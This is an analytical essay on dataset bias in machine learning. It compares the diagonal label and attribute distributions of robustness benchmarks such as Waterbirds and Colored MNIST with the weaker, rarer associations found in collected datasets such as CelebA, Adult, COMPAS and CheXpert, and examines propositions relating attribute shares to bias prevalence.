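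Lynch and colleagues made Spawrious partly because older benchmarks had become too easy. They note that group DRO, a group robustness method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, had reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. To find harder combinations of breed and background, they tried random ones and chose the final sets "based on the empirical performance of a standard ERM classifier". They don't offer a theoretical reason why some combinations are harder. With a small network, ERM scored 72.2% on the easy one-to-one set and 65.7% on the hard one. In a "many-to-many" version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap them with the other two breeds in the test. ERM scored 72.5% on the easy set of this version and 47.0% on the hard one.

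Similar selection can happen with collected data. Nam and colleagues chose sex and hair color in CelebA because the two were strongly correlated and because they had seen a model use sex to predict hair color. This is a sensible way to find a test case, but a dataset chosen because ERM fails on it cannot show how often ERM fails. Estimating that frequency would require testing the other 1,559 choices of label and attribute in CelebA.

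Benchmarks also need enough test images from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues said they balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets because the smaller groups would otherwise have "too few samples to accurately estimate performance on". A rough calculation supports them. With the training proportions, the 5,794 test images would include about 68 waterbirds on land. If a model were right on 60% of these, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The balanced test set has over 600 such images, so the margin is about 4 points. The validation set of 1,199 images would include only 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would change the measured accuracy for that group by about 7 points.

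They emphasize that their validation data, unlike most, did not come from a random split of the available training data. They balanced the validation set so they could compare training methods under stable settings, and they expected that in practice, tuning on a skewed set would be harder and noisier. They note that they could balance only Waterbirds, because they controlled how its images were made.

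MultiNLI needed a different solution because its official test set is accessible only through an online leaderboard, which doesn't report accuracy by group. The robustness benchmark therefore pools the remaining data and splits them at random, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Its test set contains about 900 examples of the rarest group, compared with roughly 150 in the official development set. This keeps the distribution intact, but it only works because MultiNLI has over 400,000 examples. CXRMultisite's designers neither rebalanced nor enlarged the test set, so its smallest group has about 68 of the 39,781 test images, the same number that Waterbirds would have had without balancing.

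### Control, cost and habit

Building a distribution artificially also lets researchers vary one thing at a time. Liang and Zou complain that with existing benchmarks "we can't easily adjust the magnitude of the shift". In their own cat and dog task, reducing the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs from 12% to 1% lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 71.5% to 56.2%. In another experiment, they tested on dogs with shelves and changed only the dogs in the training set. Accuracy was 84.4% after training on dogs with cabinets and beds, and 24.0% after training on dogs with boats and surfboards, whose usual surroundings have much less in common with those of shelves.

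Nam and colleagues varied the aligned share on the ten-digit Colored MNIST. They compared ERM with their own method, which trains one network to rely on whatever is easiest to learn and a second network that gives more weight to images the first finds hard. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set:

| Aligned share | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, their method | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | Corrupted CIFAR-10, their method |
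|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |

On Colored MNIST, the method's advantage grows from 8 to 28 percentage points as the exceptions become rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it rises from 15 to 19 points and then falls to 14. The share of aligned examples that a designer chooses can therefore more than triple a method's apparent benefit on one dataset and change it much less on another.

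They also varied the severity of the image damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10 while keeping the aligned share at 99%. ERM's accuracy fell from 35.4% with the mildest damage to 22.7% with the most severe, although the joint distribution of labels and attributes stayed the same. Severe damage makes the attribute easier to detect but also makes the object harder to recognize, so the association between label and attribute may not account for the whole drop.

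Benchmarks also use artificial data because few datasets record the attribute. Nam and colleagues call collecting such labels "a dauntingly laborious and expensive task", and Kuang and colleagues add that people sometimes don't notice the attribute at all. Designers who color digits or paste birds onto backgrounds know the attribute of every image without having to label it. When they use collected data, they tend to choose attributes that are already labeled or easy to label. CelebA and Visual Genome already had annotations, and a text search is enough to find four negation words in MultiNLI. Attributes that are easy to record are therefore likely to be overrepresented in benchmarks, and nobody knows whether they are typical of the attributes that cause problems in practice.

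Researchers reuse existing benchmarks so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) includes experiments on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BAR. It uses the same four shares of bias-conflicting training images, from 0.5% to 5%, that Nam and colleagues chose in 2020. It also describes BAR as a "real-world" dataset, a common usage that Kuang and colleagues object to. They call such benchmarks semi-synthetic because the photographs are real but the joint distribution of labels and attributes is artificial.

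Papers that use the same benchmark can study different distributions. The cat and dog version of MetaShift that Yang and colleagues use has 2,276 training images, with 8.6% in its smallest group. *HSFM* (2026) trains on 1,123 images of cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, so the surroundings identify the animal without exception. It tests on both animals with shelves. Neither training set matches Liang and Zou's versions, which have 12%, 6% or 1% exceptions. Scores on "MetaShift" or "Colored MNIST" are safe to compare across papers only after checking that the distributions match.

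### The case for a stress test

The best defense of these benchmarks is that an extreme association can isolate a mechanism. Engineers learn how a beam fails by loading it until it breaks, even if they don't expect that load in a real building. Similarly, a training set with 99% aligned examples can be informative even if no collected dataset looks like it.

With Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues could train on the same digits with and without the association between digit and color, so the fall in accuracy from 96.4% to 50.3% must be due to the colors. CelebA doesn't allow such a clean comparison. Blond men are rare in its training set, but their photographs may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as shorter hair or less reliable labels.

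The strong association also made it easier to see how the failure develops during training. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on aligned images quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only later. When they swapped label and attribute so that the association did no harm, the two losses followed almost the same curve. Their method uses the difference between the losses in the harmful case to find the conflicting images, and with a weak association that difference might have been too small to notice.

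The defense supports claims about what can happen and why, but not forecasts for ordinary data, which benchmark designers sometimes invite. Nam and colleagues presented BAR as a realistic test of their method, which raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. The method is supposed to work by giving more weight to conflicting training images, but BAR has none by design. They suggest that it helped by making the model concentrate on relatively hard images. If so, we can infer little from the result about how the method would perform on data with a normal share of conflicting images.

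The controlled experiments have a similar limit. The aligned share in Nam and colleagues' tests never fell below 95%, and the gains on Corrupted CIFAR-10 were too uneven to justify extending the trend to weaker associations. Liang and Zou tested a somewhat weaker association, with 12% exceptions. ERM had the best average accuracy of the five methods they compared, at 84.0%, and its worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 66.7% to 75.0% for the other four. With 1% exceptions, three of those four beat ERM in the worst group, by up to 6 points.

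These differences are small for a test set with 144 images per group, where the margin of error is about 7 or 8 points. The ERM code also implicitly sampled minority domains more often, so the comparison may understate what the other methods gain over ordinary training. Even so, no method had a clear advantage at 12%, which would have been hard to predict from a gain of 28 points on digits with 99.5% aligned colors.

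## What do the distributions in collected datasets look like?

Most of the collected datasets for which figures exist have either a weak association between label and attribute or a strong one confined to a small share of the examples. The direct comparison with benchmarks comes from Kuang and colleagues, who looked mainly at four pairs of label and attribute:

- **Sex and skateboards in COCO**, a large collection of photographs from the internet.
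- **Risk level and race in COMPAS**, the scores that a commercial program gave to criminal defendants.
- **Income and race in Adult**, a table of Americans from census survey data.
- **Creditworthiness and age in German Credit**, a table of 1,000 loan applicants.

They report a bias prevalence of 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS at a threshold of 0.1 nats, compared with 1 for the benchmarks. For Adult and German Credit, they plot the joint distributions and conclude that neither has the diagonal shape of a benchmark.

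### What the low figures mean

A prevalence of 0.08 means that the attribute values above the threshold cover 8% of the COCO examples. Neither sex is that rare, so the attribute must be the presence of a skateboard and the label must be sex. This fits the example's origin in earlier research on image captioning programs that predict a person's sex from nearby objects.

Bias magnitude and prevalence depend on which of the two variables is the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people in a photo collection are men, 8% of people appear with a skateboard, and 90% of those are men. If sex is the label, the bias magnitude is 0.51 nats for the presence of a skateboard and 0.002 for its absence, so the prevalence is 0.08. If the skateboard is the label, the magnitudes are 0.02 for men and 0.07 for women, and the prevalence is zero, because only about 14% of men appear with a skateboard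 and so sex is a poor predictor of one. Phi is 0.24 in both cases.

About half of the defendants in the COMPAS data are Black, so they can't be among the 15% above the threshold, who must belong to smaller racial groups. Yet COMPAS is famous for its bias against Black defendants, and that association is too weak to meet this threshold.

A threshold of 0.1 nats is fairly demanding. If two labels are equally common overall, an attribute value passes it only if it raises one label's share from 50% to more than 71%. A gap of 15 percentage points between a group and the whole dataset would be serious in a court or a bank, but it would fall below the threshold. Low prevalence therefore shows that a dataset differs from Waterbirds, but not that its labels are distributed similarly across groups. Kuang and colleagues also note that models pick up even weak associations.

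### Heavy makeup in CelebA

Kuang and colleagues also found a label and attribute in a collected dataset whose distribution does look like a benchmark's. When the label is heavy makeup and the attribute is sex, the CelebA photographs form a diagonal, with most women wearing heavy makeup and most men not. Models trained on this pair do badly on men with heavy makeup and women without it, just as a bird classifier does badly on waterbirds on land.

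Blond hair and sex do not form a diagonal in the same photographs, because only 24% of the women in the training set are blond. The shape depends on which label and attribute are paired, so it makes little sense to call CelebA as a whole "diagonal" or "realistic". It also depends on how strictly annotators apply a label. If they had reserved "heavy" for stage makeup and marked fewer than half of the women, the diagonal for makeup and sex would have disappeared.

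This counterexample shows that diagonal distributions can arise without a designer. We can't use it to estimate how common they are, because Kuang and colleagues took it from experiments by Nam and colleagues, who were looking for cases where a model relies on the wrong attribute.

### Income by race and sex

Published counts allow a closer look at several datasets. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, list the number of people in Adult by race and by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The base rates and bias magnitudes follow from their counts:

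| Race | People | Share of dataset | Earning over $50,000 | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40,786 | 85.6% | 25.7% | 0.0006 |
| Black | 4,535 | 9.5% | 12.2% | 0.054 |
| Other | 2,300 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 0.002 |
| All | 47,621 | 100% | 24.2% | |

In Adult, the lower income is the more common label for every race, so knowing someone's race never changes the best guess of their income. Cramér's V between race and income is 0.09, which counts as weak. Prevalence is zero at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.095 at a threshold of 0.05, because Black people pass the lower threshold. Waterbirds is very different on all of these measures. But a Black person in Adult is less than half as likely as a White person to have the higher income, and a model could learn to use that difference.

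The table shows an imbalance that benchmarks seldom have. White people make up so much of the dataset that their base rate must be close to the overall one, so almost all of the divergence is in the smaller groups. This happens in any dataset with one very large group, whatever the label.

The label in Adult is more strongly associated with sex than with race. The documentation of Lale, an open-source machine learning library, gives Adult a disparate impact of 0.23, with sex and race as the protected attributes. Disparate impact is the rate of favorable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. For race alone, comparing everyone else with White people, the counts above give 0.60. If the 0.23 compares women who are not White with White men, and if the two effects multiply, women's base rate is about 0.38 times men's. About a third of the people in Adult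 are women, so the base rates would be roughly 30% for men and 12% for women. That implies a phi of about 0.2 and magnitudes of 0.01 for men and 0.06 for women. By these estimates, the association between sex and the label in Adult is much weaker than the one between sex and blond hair in CelebA, where phi is 0.31.

Other tabular datasets also have unequal base rates. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) finds that outcomes differ across demographic groups in Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS, a survey of medical care in the United States. In German Credit, lenders turned down younger applicants noticeably more often, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the dataset has only 1,000 people. If a group has 150 applicants and a denial rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 7 percentage points.

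### Chest X-rays by race and sex

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. You and colleagues give its counts by race, sex and whether the X-ray shows any illness. For the training set:

| Patients | X-rays | Share of dataset | No illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4,383 | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Black men | 4,594 | 2.7% | 11.8% |
| White women | 37,166 | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| White men | 57,052 | 34.1% | 9.5% |
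| Other women | 26,382 | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Other men | 37,516 | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| All | 167,093 | 100% | 10.1% |

The base rates span only 2.4 percentage points. The largest bias magnitude, for Black men, is 0.0015 nats, compared with 0.96 nats for a water background in Waterbirds. For sex alone, phi is 0.005.

CheXpert nevertheless has about 100 times as many X-rays of White men with an illness (51,606) as of Black women without one (506). Many benchmarks are just as uneven, but for a different reason. Black women and healthy X-rays are both rare in CheXpert, and if the two were unrelated, we would expect 443 healthy X-rays of Black women, which is fewer than the actual 506. In Waterbirds, independence between bird and background would give 825 waterbirds on land, but there are only 56. A tiny group therefore doesn't prove an association, and a reader who sees only the group sizes could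 mistake CheXpert for a dataset like Waterbirds.

The two situations can produce similar scores. You et al. trained the final layer of CLIP on CheXpert with ERM, which reached an average accuracy of 90.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%. Always answering "illness" would be right on 90.5% of the test images but score zero in every healthy group. The low worst-group accuracy is probably due to the rarity of healthy X-rays, since race and sex are only weakly associated with illness in this dataset.

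Small groups also make base rates unstable. In the training set, the shares of healthy X-rays among Black women and Black men differ by 0.3 points. In the test set, which has 877 X-rays of Black women and 919 of Black men, they differ by 2.7 points (10.7% and 13.4%), although nothing about the hospital had changed.

MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, shows a somewhat stronger association. Yang and colleagues prepared it with the same label and six groups, and report a Cramér's V of 0.15, compared with 0.03 for CheXpert. They also report that one value of the label is 20 percentage points more common than the other, a split of about 60 to 40. These figures imply that the groups' base rates typically lie about 7 percentage points from the overall rate (0.15 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.073).

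Labels in MIMIC-CXR are nearly balanced, so a group's rate needs to differ from the overall rate by only 10 percentage points for the group to have a different most common label. In CheXpert, it would need to differ by 40 points. A dataset with balanced labels can therefore have a different most common label in each group, as a diagonal requires, even when the association is weak. So it's safer to judge a dataset by the size of its associations than by whether a plot of its cells looks diagonal.

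### Strong associations with rare attribute values

MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, resembles COCO. Yang and colleagues report that the three labels are almost equally common, that the two attribute values differ in frequency by 86 percentage points, and that Cramér's V is 0.25. So about 7% of the sentence pairs have a negation word. A V of 0.25 then implies that about 76% of those pairs are contradictions, compared with a third of the whole dataset.

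This gives negation a bias magnitude of about 0.4 nats, close to that of a land background in Waterbirds. The other 93% of sentence pairs have a magnitude near zero, so prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is about 0.07, almost the same as in COCO. In both datasets, the attribute has a rare value that is informative about the label and a common value that is almost uninformative.

The table collects these results. Yang and colleagues calculated the values of V, except for Adult. The MIMIC-CXR figure in the last column is an upper limit based on mutual information, which they give as 0.01 nats. Mutual information is the average bias magnitude with the two distributions swapped, so groups with a magnitude above 0.1 can make up no more than 15% of the images, allowing for rounding.

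| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Cramér's V | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 0.87 | 1 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation | 0.25 | about 0.07 |
| MIMIC-CXR | No illness | Race and sex | 0.15 | at most 0.15 (reverse order) |
| Adult | Income | Race | 0.09 | 0 |
| CheXpert | No illness | Race and sex | 0.03 | 0 |
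| MIMICNotes (hospital notes) | Death | Sex | 0.01 | 0 |
| COCO | Sex | Skateboard | – | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | Risk level | Race | – | 0.15 |

The collected datasets lie well below Waterbirds on both measures, which supports Kuang and colleagues. But the collected datasets differ from the benchmarks in the kind of attribute they use as well as in how they were made. In benchmarks with a diagonal distribution, the attribute is usually a background, a color or some other part of the setting, whereas in most of the collected datasets it is race, sex or age. Income and illness vary a great deal within any race or sex, so an attribute of this kind can seldom come close to determining the label. A setting can, even when nobody designs the dataset that way. For example, nearly every photograph of a whale has water in it.

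A fair test would compare designed and collected data with the same kind of attribute. Only the COCO and MultiNLI rows in the table come close to this, and in both the association is strong but rare. These are only two pairs, and researchers noticed each because its association was strong, so they are not enough to show what is typical of settings and objects in ordinary photographs or texts.

### A larger collection of tabular data

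Most papers on fairness methods use a handful of datasets at most, according to *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (2023), which provides software for loading 20. The larger FairGround corpus, described in *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), contains 44 tabular datasets, which range from 118 to over 3.2 million rows. Combining these datasets with their sensitive attributes, alone or in pairs, produced 136 scenarios.

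For each scenario, the FairGround software can calculate each group's share and base rate, and the difference and ratio between the base rates. According to its documentation, *FairML Datasets*, a single command produces these figures. They would show the spread of associations across far more pairs than the few with published bias magnitudes. In Simson and colleagues' experiments, the base-rate difference was important for predicting the effect of some fairness methods and irrelevant for others.

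The corpus also helps show how easily a model can detect the sensitive attribute, which a table of counts can't show. Simson and colleagues train a random forest, a standard prediction method, to guess the attribute from the other columns. This is sometimes trivial. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) keeps marital status in a dataset of credit card customers but not in Adult, where its values give away a person's sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) traces such links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the dependencies among the columns. An attribute may be related to the label directly, or only through something else such as occupation.

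The 136 scenarios are not independent, because the 44 datasets behind them come from only about 22 sources, three of which are simulations. Ten of the datasets are versions of five tasks from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Four are versions of one Portuguese bank's marketing data, four of German Credit, three of COMPAS and three of MEPS. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. An average over all the scenarios would mostly describe American surveys and courts, and would count some sources many times.

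### What the label records

The tables in these "real-world" datasets depend on what somebody decided to record as the label, as well as on the people they describe. The clearest case is COMPAS, where the risk level that Kuang and colleagues use is the output of a program. Its association with race therefore describes how the program scores defendants, and a classifier trained on this label learns to imitate the program.

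The other label in the data that the news organization ProPublica published is whether a defendant was recorded as reoffending within two years, and many studies use it. This label is closer to behavior, but it depends on policing. If 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and 70% in the other, the recorded base rates are 20% and 28%. Group is then associated with the label even though it is not associated with reoffending.

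The problem with Adult is that its label splits a continuous quantity, income, at $50,000. By the counts above, this threshold is the 76th percentile for the whole dataset, the 74th for White people and the 88th for Black people. *Retiring Adult* (2021) critically examines the dataset's origin and limitations and offers replacements based on other census data.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of cutoff could matter. Assume that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve with the same spread for Black and White people. The shares above $50,000 then place the two curves about half a standard deviation apart, and from this one can work out the table for any other cutoff:

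| Cutoff | White people above | Black people above | Difference | Ratio | Magnitude for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White median | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.61 | 0.067 |
| $50,000 (observed) | 25.7% | 12.2% | 13.5 points | 0.48 | 0.055 |
| Top 5% of White incomes | 5% | 1.6% | 3.4 points | 0.31 | 0.021 |

The magnitudes exclude people of other races. As the income cutoff rises, the difference in base rates and the bias magnitude shrink, but the ratio gets worse. Someone could therefore make the Adult dataset look more or less biased by moving the cutoff and choosing the measure, without changing anyone's income.

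A dataset's label can be far from the purpose of the original study. Law school data, for example, come from a national study of who passes the American bar exam, but *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* uses the label "ugpagt3" for one version, evidently meaning whether a student's undergraduate grade point average was above 3. Race may be associated differently with college grades than with passing the bar.

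### Who is in the dataset

Selection can change base rates as much as labeling can. For any group, the odds of a label in the dataset are the odds in the population multiplied by

P(included | label, group) / P(included | other label, group).

If this ratio is the same for every group, selection multiplies all the odds by the same factor and does not change the odds ratios between groups. If the ratio varies between groups, selection can create, hide or reverse an association.

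About 90% of the X-rays in CheXpert show an illness, a much higher share than in California's population, because doctors order X-rays for patients they are worried about. The same label splits about 60 to 40 in the Boston data. In CheXpert, the odds of a healthy X-ray are 0.134 for Black men and 0.104 for White women, or 29% higher for Black men. The two groups could be equally healthy in the population if the inclusion ratio for healthy people were 29% higher for Black men, for example because doctors sent them for more routine X-rays. They could also differ by much more than they do in the dataset, and we can't tell from the table which is true.

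One dataset in FairGround covers people whom New York police stopped and questioned, so it can't give the base rates among all the city's residents. Its distribution may be the right one for building a tool that police use during stops, but a study of crime across the city would need different data.

Adult comes from a census survey, which reaches a broader public, but it covers the United States in March 1994. Newer and larger surveys fix some of its problems. The American Community Survey income task in FairGround has 1,664,500 rows, about 50 times as many as the version of Adult there. With that many rows, chance differences between groups almost disappear. But Simson and colleagues, citing *Retiring Adult*, point out that more data doesn't necessarily reduce the underlying disparities, since they come from lasting inequalities.

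### How analysts group people

Analysts also change the table when they merge groups. Many fairness methods accept only two groups, so FairGround by default sorts the values of a sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority when it prepares data for such methods. For race in Adult, this groups Black people with everyone else who isn't White. The merged group has a base rate of 15.4% and a bias magnitude of 0.026, half the magnitude for Black people alone. Cramér's V falls only from 0.093 to 0.084, so someone who checked only V might miss the drop in bias magnitude.

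Merging groups hides the most when the merged group is large. In CheXpert, "Other" covers 38% of the X-rays, and a table with only these three races can't show differences among the people in that category. Dropping small groups has a similar effect. Studies of COMPAS often keep only Black and white defendants, which leaves out groups that together make up 15% of defendants.

Age, like income, needs a cutoff to divide people into groups. One version of German Credit in FairGround records whether an applicant is over 25, while others keep age in years. Simson and colleagues list "severe coding mistakes" among the known flaws of the three most popular fairness datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit). Their corpus includes a corrected version of German Credit called South German Credit.

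A dataset's name may not identify a single table. FairGround's three versions of COMPAS have 11,757, 6,172 and 4,743 rows, and Simson and colleagues rejected other versions partly because they couldn't establish how these differed from the original. Fabris, Messina and colleagues argue in *Tackling Documentation Debt* that researchers can use data appropriately only if it is adequately documented, and that fairness research as a whole has fallen behind on documentation. A base rate for "COMPAS by race" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version, label, racial categories and exclusion rules.

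## Why do collected datasets rarely show the benchmark pattern?

Collected datasets rarely show the benchmark pattern partly because both values of an attribute can be strongly biased only if the label and the attribute are about equally common. People who collect data for other purposes have no reason to arrange that. Kuang and colleagues make this argument in two mathematical propositions about a binary label and a binary attribute.

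### How one attribute value limits the other

As in the Waterbirds example, let p be the share of positive labels, q the share of examples with the attribute value associated with positive labels, and τ the share of positive labels among those examples. The excess of this value is τ − p, which is how far the share of positive labels among its examples exceeds the share in the whole dataset. The excess of the other value is how far the share of negative labels among its examples exceeds the share in the whole dataset.

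If r is the share of positive labels among examples with the other value, the overall share is a weighted average:

p = qτ + (1 − q)r

Rearranging gives (1 − q)(p − r) = q(τ − p). When the share of positive labels falls by p − r, the share of negative labels rises by the same amount, so p − r is the other value's excess. Therefore

excess(−) = [q / (1 − q)] × excess(+).

In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds is 62.0 percentage points higher among images with a water background than in the whole dataset. Water is the background in 25.9% of the images (q = 0.259), so q/(1 − q) is 0.349, and the share of landbirds must be 0.349 × 62.0 = 21.6 points higher among images with a land background than in the whole dataset. If only 5% of the images had a water background, the same 62.0-point difference for water would imply a difference of just 3.3 points for land.

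### How closely the shares must match

The criterion in the proofs is each value's excess divided by its maximum possible excess, which we call the relative bias. The maximum is 1 − p for the value that goes with positive labels and p for the other. We suppose that both values must have a relative bias of at least θ.

- **Lower bound on q.** The first excess is at most 1 − p, so the other is at most (1 − p)q/(1 − q). This has to reach θp, which requires q ≥ θp / (1 − p + θp).
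- **Upper bound on q.** The first value needs τ ≥ p + θ(1 − p). But qτ is the share of examples with both the value and the positive label, so it cannot exceed p. This requires q ≤ p / [p + θ(1 − p)].

With a label share of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.5, the lower bound is 0.075/0.925 = 0.08 and the upper bound is 0.15/0.575 = 0.26. Other thresholds give these ranges for q:

| Threshold θ | Label share 0.15 | Label share 0.50 |
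|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.64 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 to 0.26 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.149 to 0.151 | 0.497 to 0.503 |

The proof of Proposition 1 shows that the attribute value and the label must have equal shares only in the limit, as θ approaches 1, although the proposition's wording suggests that high prevalence requires equal shares. At a threshold of 0.5, the attribute value can be 1.7 times as common as the label, or about half as common.

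Both bounds are simpler in terms of the odds p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q). The two relative biases differ by a factor equal to the ratio of these odds, and neither can exceed 1, so the weaker one is at most the smaller odds divided by the larger. For blond hair and women in CelebA, the odds are 0.175 and 1.38, which caps the weaker relative bias at 0.13. Even if every blond person were a woman, the table would not be diagonal unless the shares of blond people and women also changed.

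The same kind of mismatch keeps phi below 1. In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) conclude that phi measures whether two events are the same event and is a poor measure of dependence. They call dependence perfect when at least one cell of the table is empty, because the rarer event then occurs only when the more common one does, or never occurs with it.

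One of their examples is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The death rate was twelve times as high without vaccination, yet phi is only 0.23. Phi is low because far fewer patients died (6%) than were unvaccinated (44%). Cole's coefficient, which has the same formula as Ducher's Z for a positive association, is 0.83. The bias magnitudes are 0.06 nats for vaccinated patients and 0.02 nats for unvaccinated patients, both below a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence at that threshold is zero despite the difference in death rates.

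Benchmark recipes usually produce matching label and attribute shares even when nobody intends it. If a share s of each label's examples has the matching attribute value, the attribute's share q differs from the label's share p by only (1 − s)(1 − 2p). In Waterbirds that is 0.05 × 0.54, or 2.7 points. In CXRMultisite, the label is too rare for such a small difference to make the shares match. About 11% of the images come from the hospital with most of the pneumonia patients, which caps the weaker relative bias at about 0.14.

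### Rare labels and rare attributes

Proposition 2 covers the case where the shares match (p = q) and both become small while the relative bias stays the same. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 examples, both shares are 0.05, and the relative bias is 0.9. Then 905 of the 1,000 examples with the rare attribute value have the positive label, compared with 95 of the 19,000 without it.

The rare value raises the share of positive labels from 5% to 90.5%, and its bias magnitude (the KL divergence from the overall label distribution) is

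0.05 ln(0.05/0.905) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.095) = −0.14 + 2.19 = 2.04 nats.

The common value raises the share of negative labels only from 95% to 99.5%, and its magnitude is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.995) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.005) = −0.04 + 0.12 = 0.07 nats.

At a threshold of 0.1, only the rare value counts as biased, so the prevalence is 0.05. With the relative bias still at 0.9, the magnitudes change with the shares as follows:

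| Share of label and of attribute value | Magnitude, rare value | Magnitude, common value | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When an attribute and a label are both rare, the two halves of the diagonal cannot both be strong. Most examples have neither, so knowing that an example lacks the attribute adds little, because it probably lacked the label anyway. According to Kuang and colleagues' summary of the proposition, high prevalence implies uniform shares, meaning that labels and attribute values split evenly. This again overstates the result, because prevalence in the table stays at 1 until the shares fall to about 7%, and Waterbirds has a prevalence of 1 at this threshold with shares of 23% and 26%.

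Strong but rare associations are easy to find in collected data. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) reports that, on average across 39 facial attributes in CelebA, 80% of the people with an attribute are of the same sex. Suppose sex is the label, and 10% of the photographs show an attribute for which that 80% are men. Men make up 42% of the dataset, so they are 38% of the people without the attribute. The magnitudes are 0.35 for the attribute's presence and 0.004 for its absence, and the prevalence is 0.10, close to the figures for COCO and MultiNLI.

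### How much depends on the measure

Any measure of the absolute change in shares would rank the two values in Proposition 2 the same way KL divergence does, so the imbalance between them does not come from KL divergence alone. In the example with 20,000 cases, the rare value has an excess of 85.5 points and the common value has an excess of 4.5 points, as follows from the identity.

Whether the common value counts as unbiased depends on the measure. When the shares match, both values have the same relative bias, here 0.9, so both are strongly biased by the criterion in Proposition 1 and the prevalence is 1. By the KL criterion, the prevalence is 0.05. Phi is 0.9, slightly higher than in Waterbirds.

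The KL result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the number of positive examples without the attribute and the number of negative examples with it each fell from 95 to 47, the magnitude of the common value would rise to 0.104. This change in fewer than 100 of the 20,000 examples would raise prevalence from 0.05 to 1.

The shortcut can still be useful to a model when prevalence is low. Predicting the label from the attribute alone is right on 99% of these examples, compared with 95% for always predicting the negative label. This shortcut misclassifies the 95 positive examples without the attribute, just as relying on the background misclassifies the 56 waterbirds on land, although the KL criterion classes the 95 as bias-neutral.

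### How often do the shares match?

The propositions limit what a table can look like, but they don't establish how often the shares match in practice. The survey by Le Quy and colleagues allows a partial check because it gives label ratios for 13 fairness datasets with two labels. In eight of them, the rarer label makes up less than a quarter of the examples, so an attribute that splits people evenly, as sex roughly does in many populations, would cap the weaker relative bias at one third.

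The table compares that cap with the weaker relative bias observed. The Adult row uses the counts from Konti and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated from the survey's figures. KDD Census-Income is a larger American dataset with nearly the same task as Adult.

| Dataset | Label and its share | Attribute value and its share | Cap | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000, 24% | White, 86% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
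| KDD Census-Income | Income over $50,000, 6% | Men, 48% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| German Credit | Bad credit, 30% | Aged 25 or under, 19% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| German Credit | Bad credit, 30% | Women, 31% | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Mismatched shares are enough to rule out a diagonal in the two income datasets. In German Credit, the shares of women and of bad credit are almost equal, but the association is weak, with bad credit recorded for 35.2% of women and 27.7% of men. Matching shares make a diagonal possible, but they don't by themselves make the association strong.

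The direction of the association also matters. In Adult, 22.5% of people are younger than 25 or older than 60, and they have the higher income less often than other people. To fit the benchmark pattern, their share would have to match the 75% of people with the lower income, not the about 25% with the higher income.

Faces provide some closer matches. *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) lists how far each CelebA attribute is from an even split, and *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) gives the share of women among the people with each attribute. Together they give approximate relative biases, with the facial attribute as the label and sex as the attribute:

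| Label | Share of people | Women among them | Relative bias, women | Relative bias, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 47% | 99% | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Heavy makeup | 39% | 100% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair | 15% | 94% | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Baldness | 2% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.03 |

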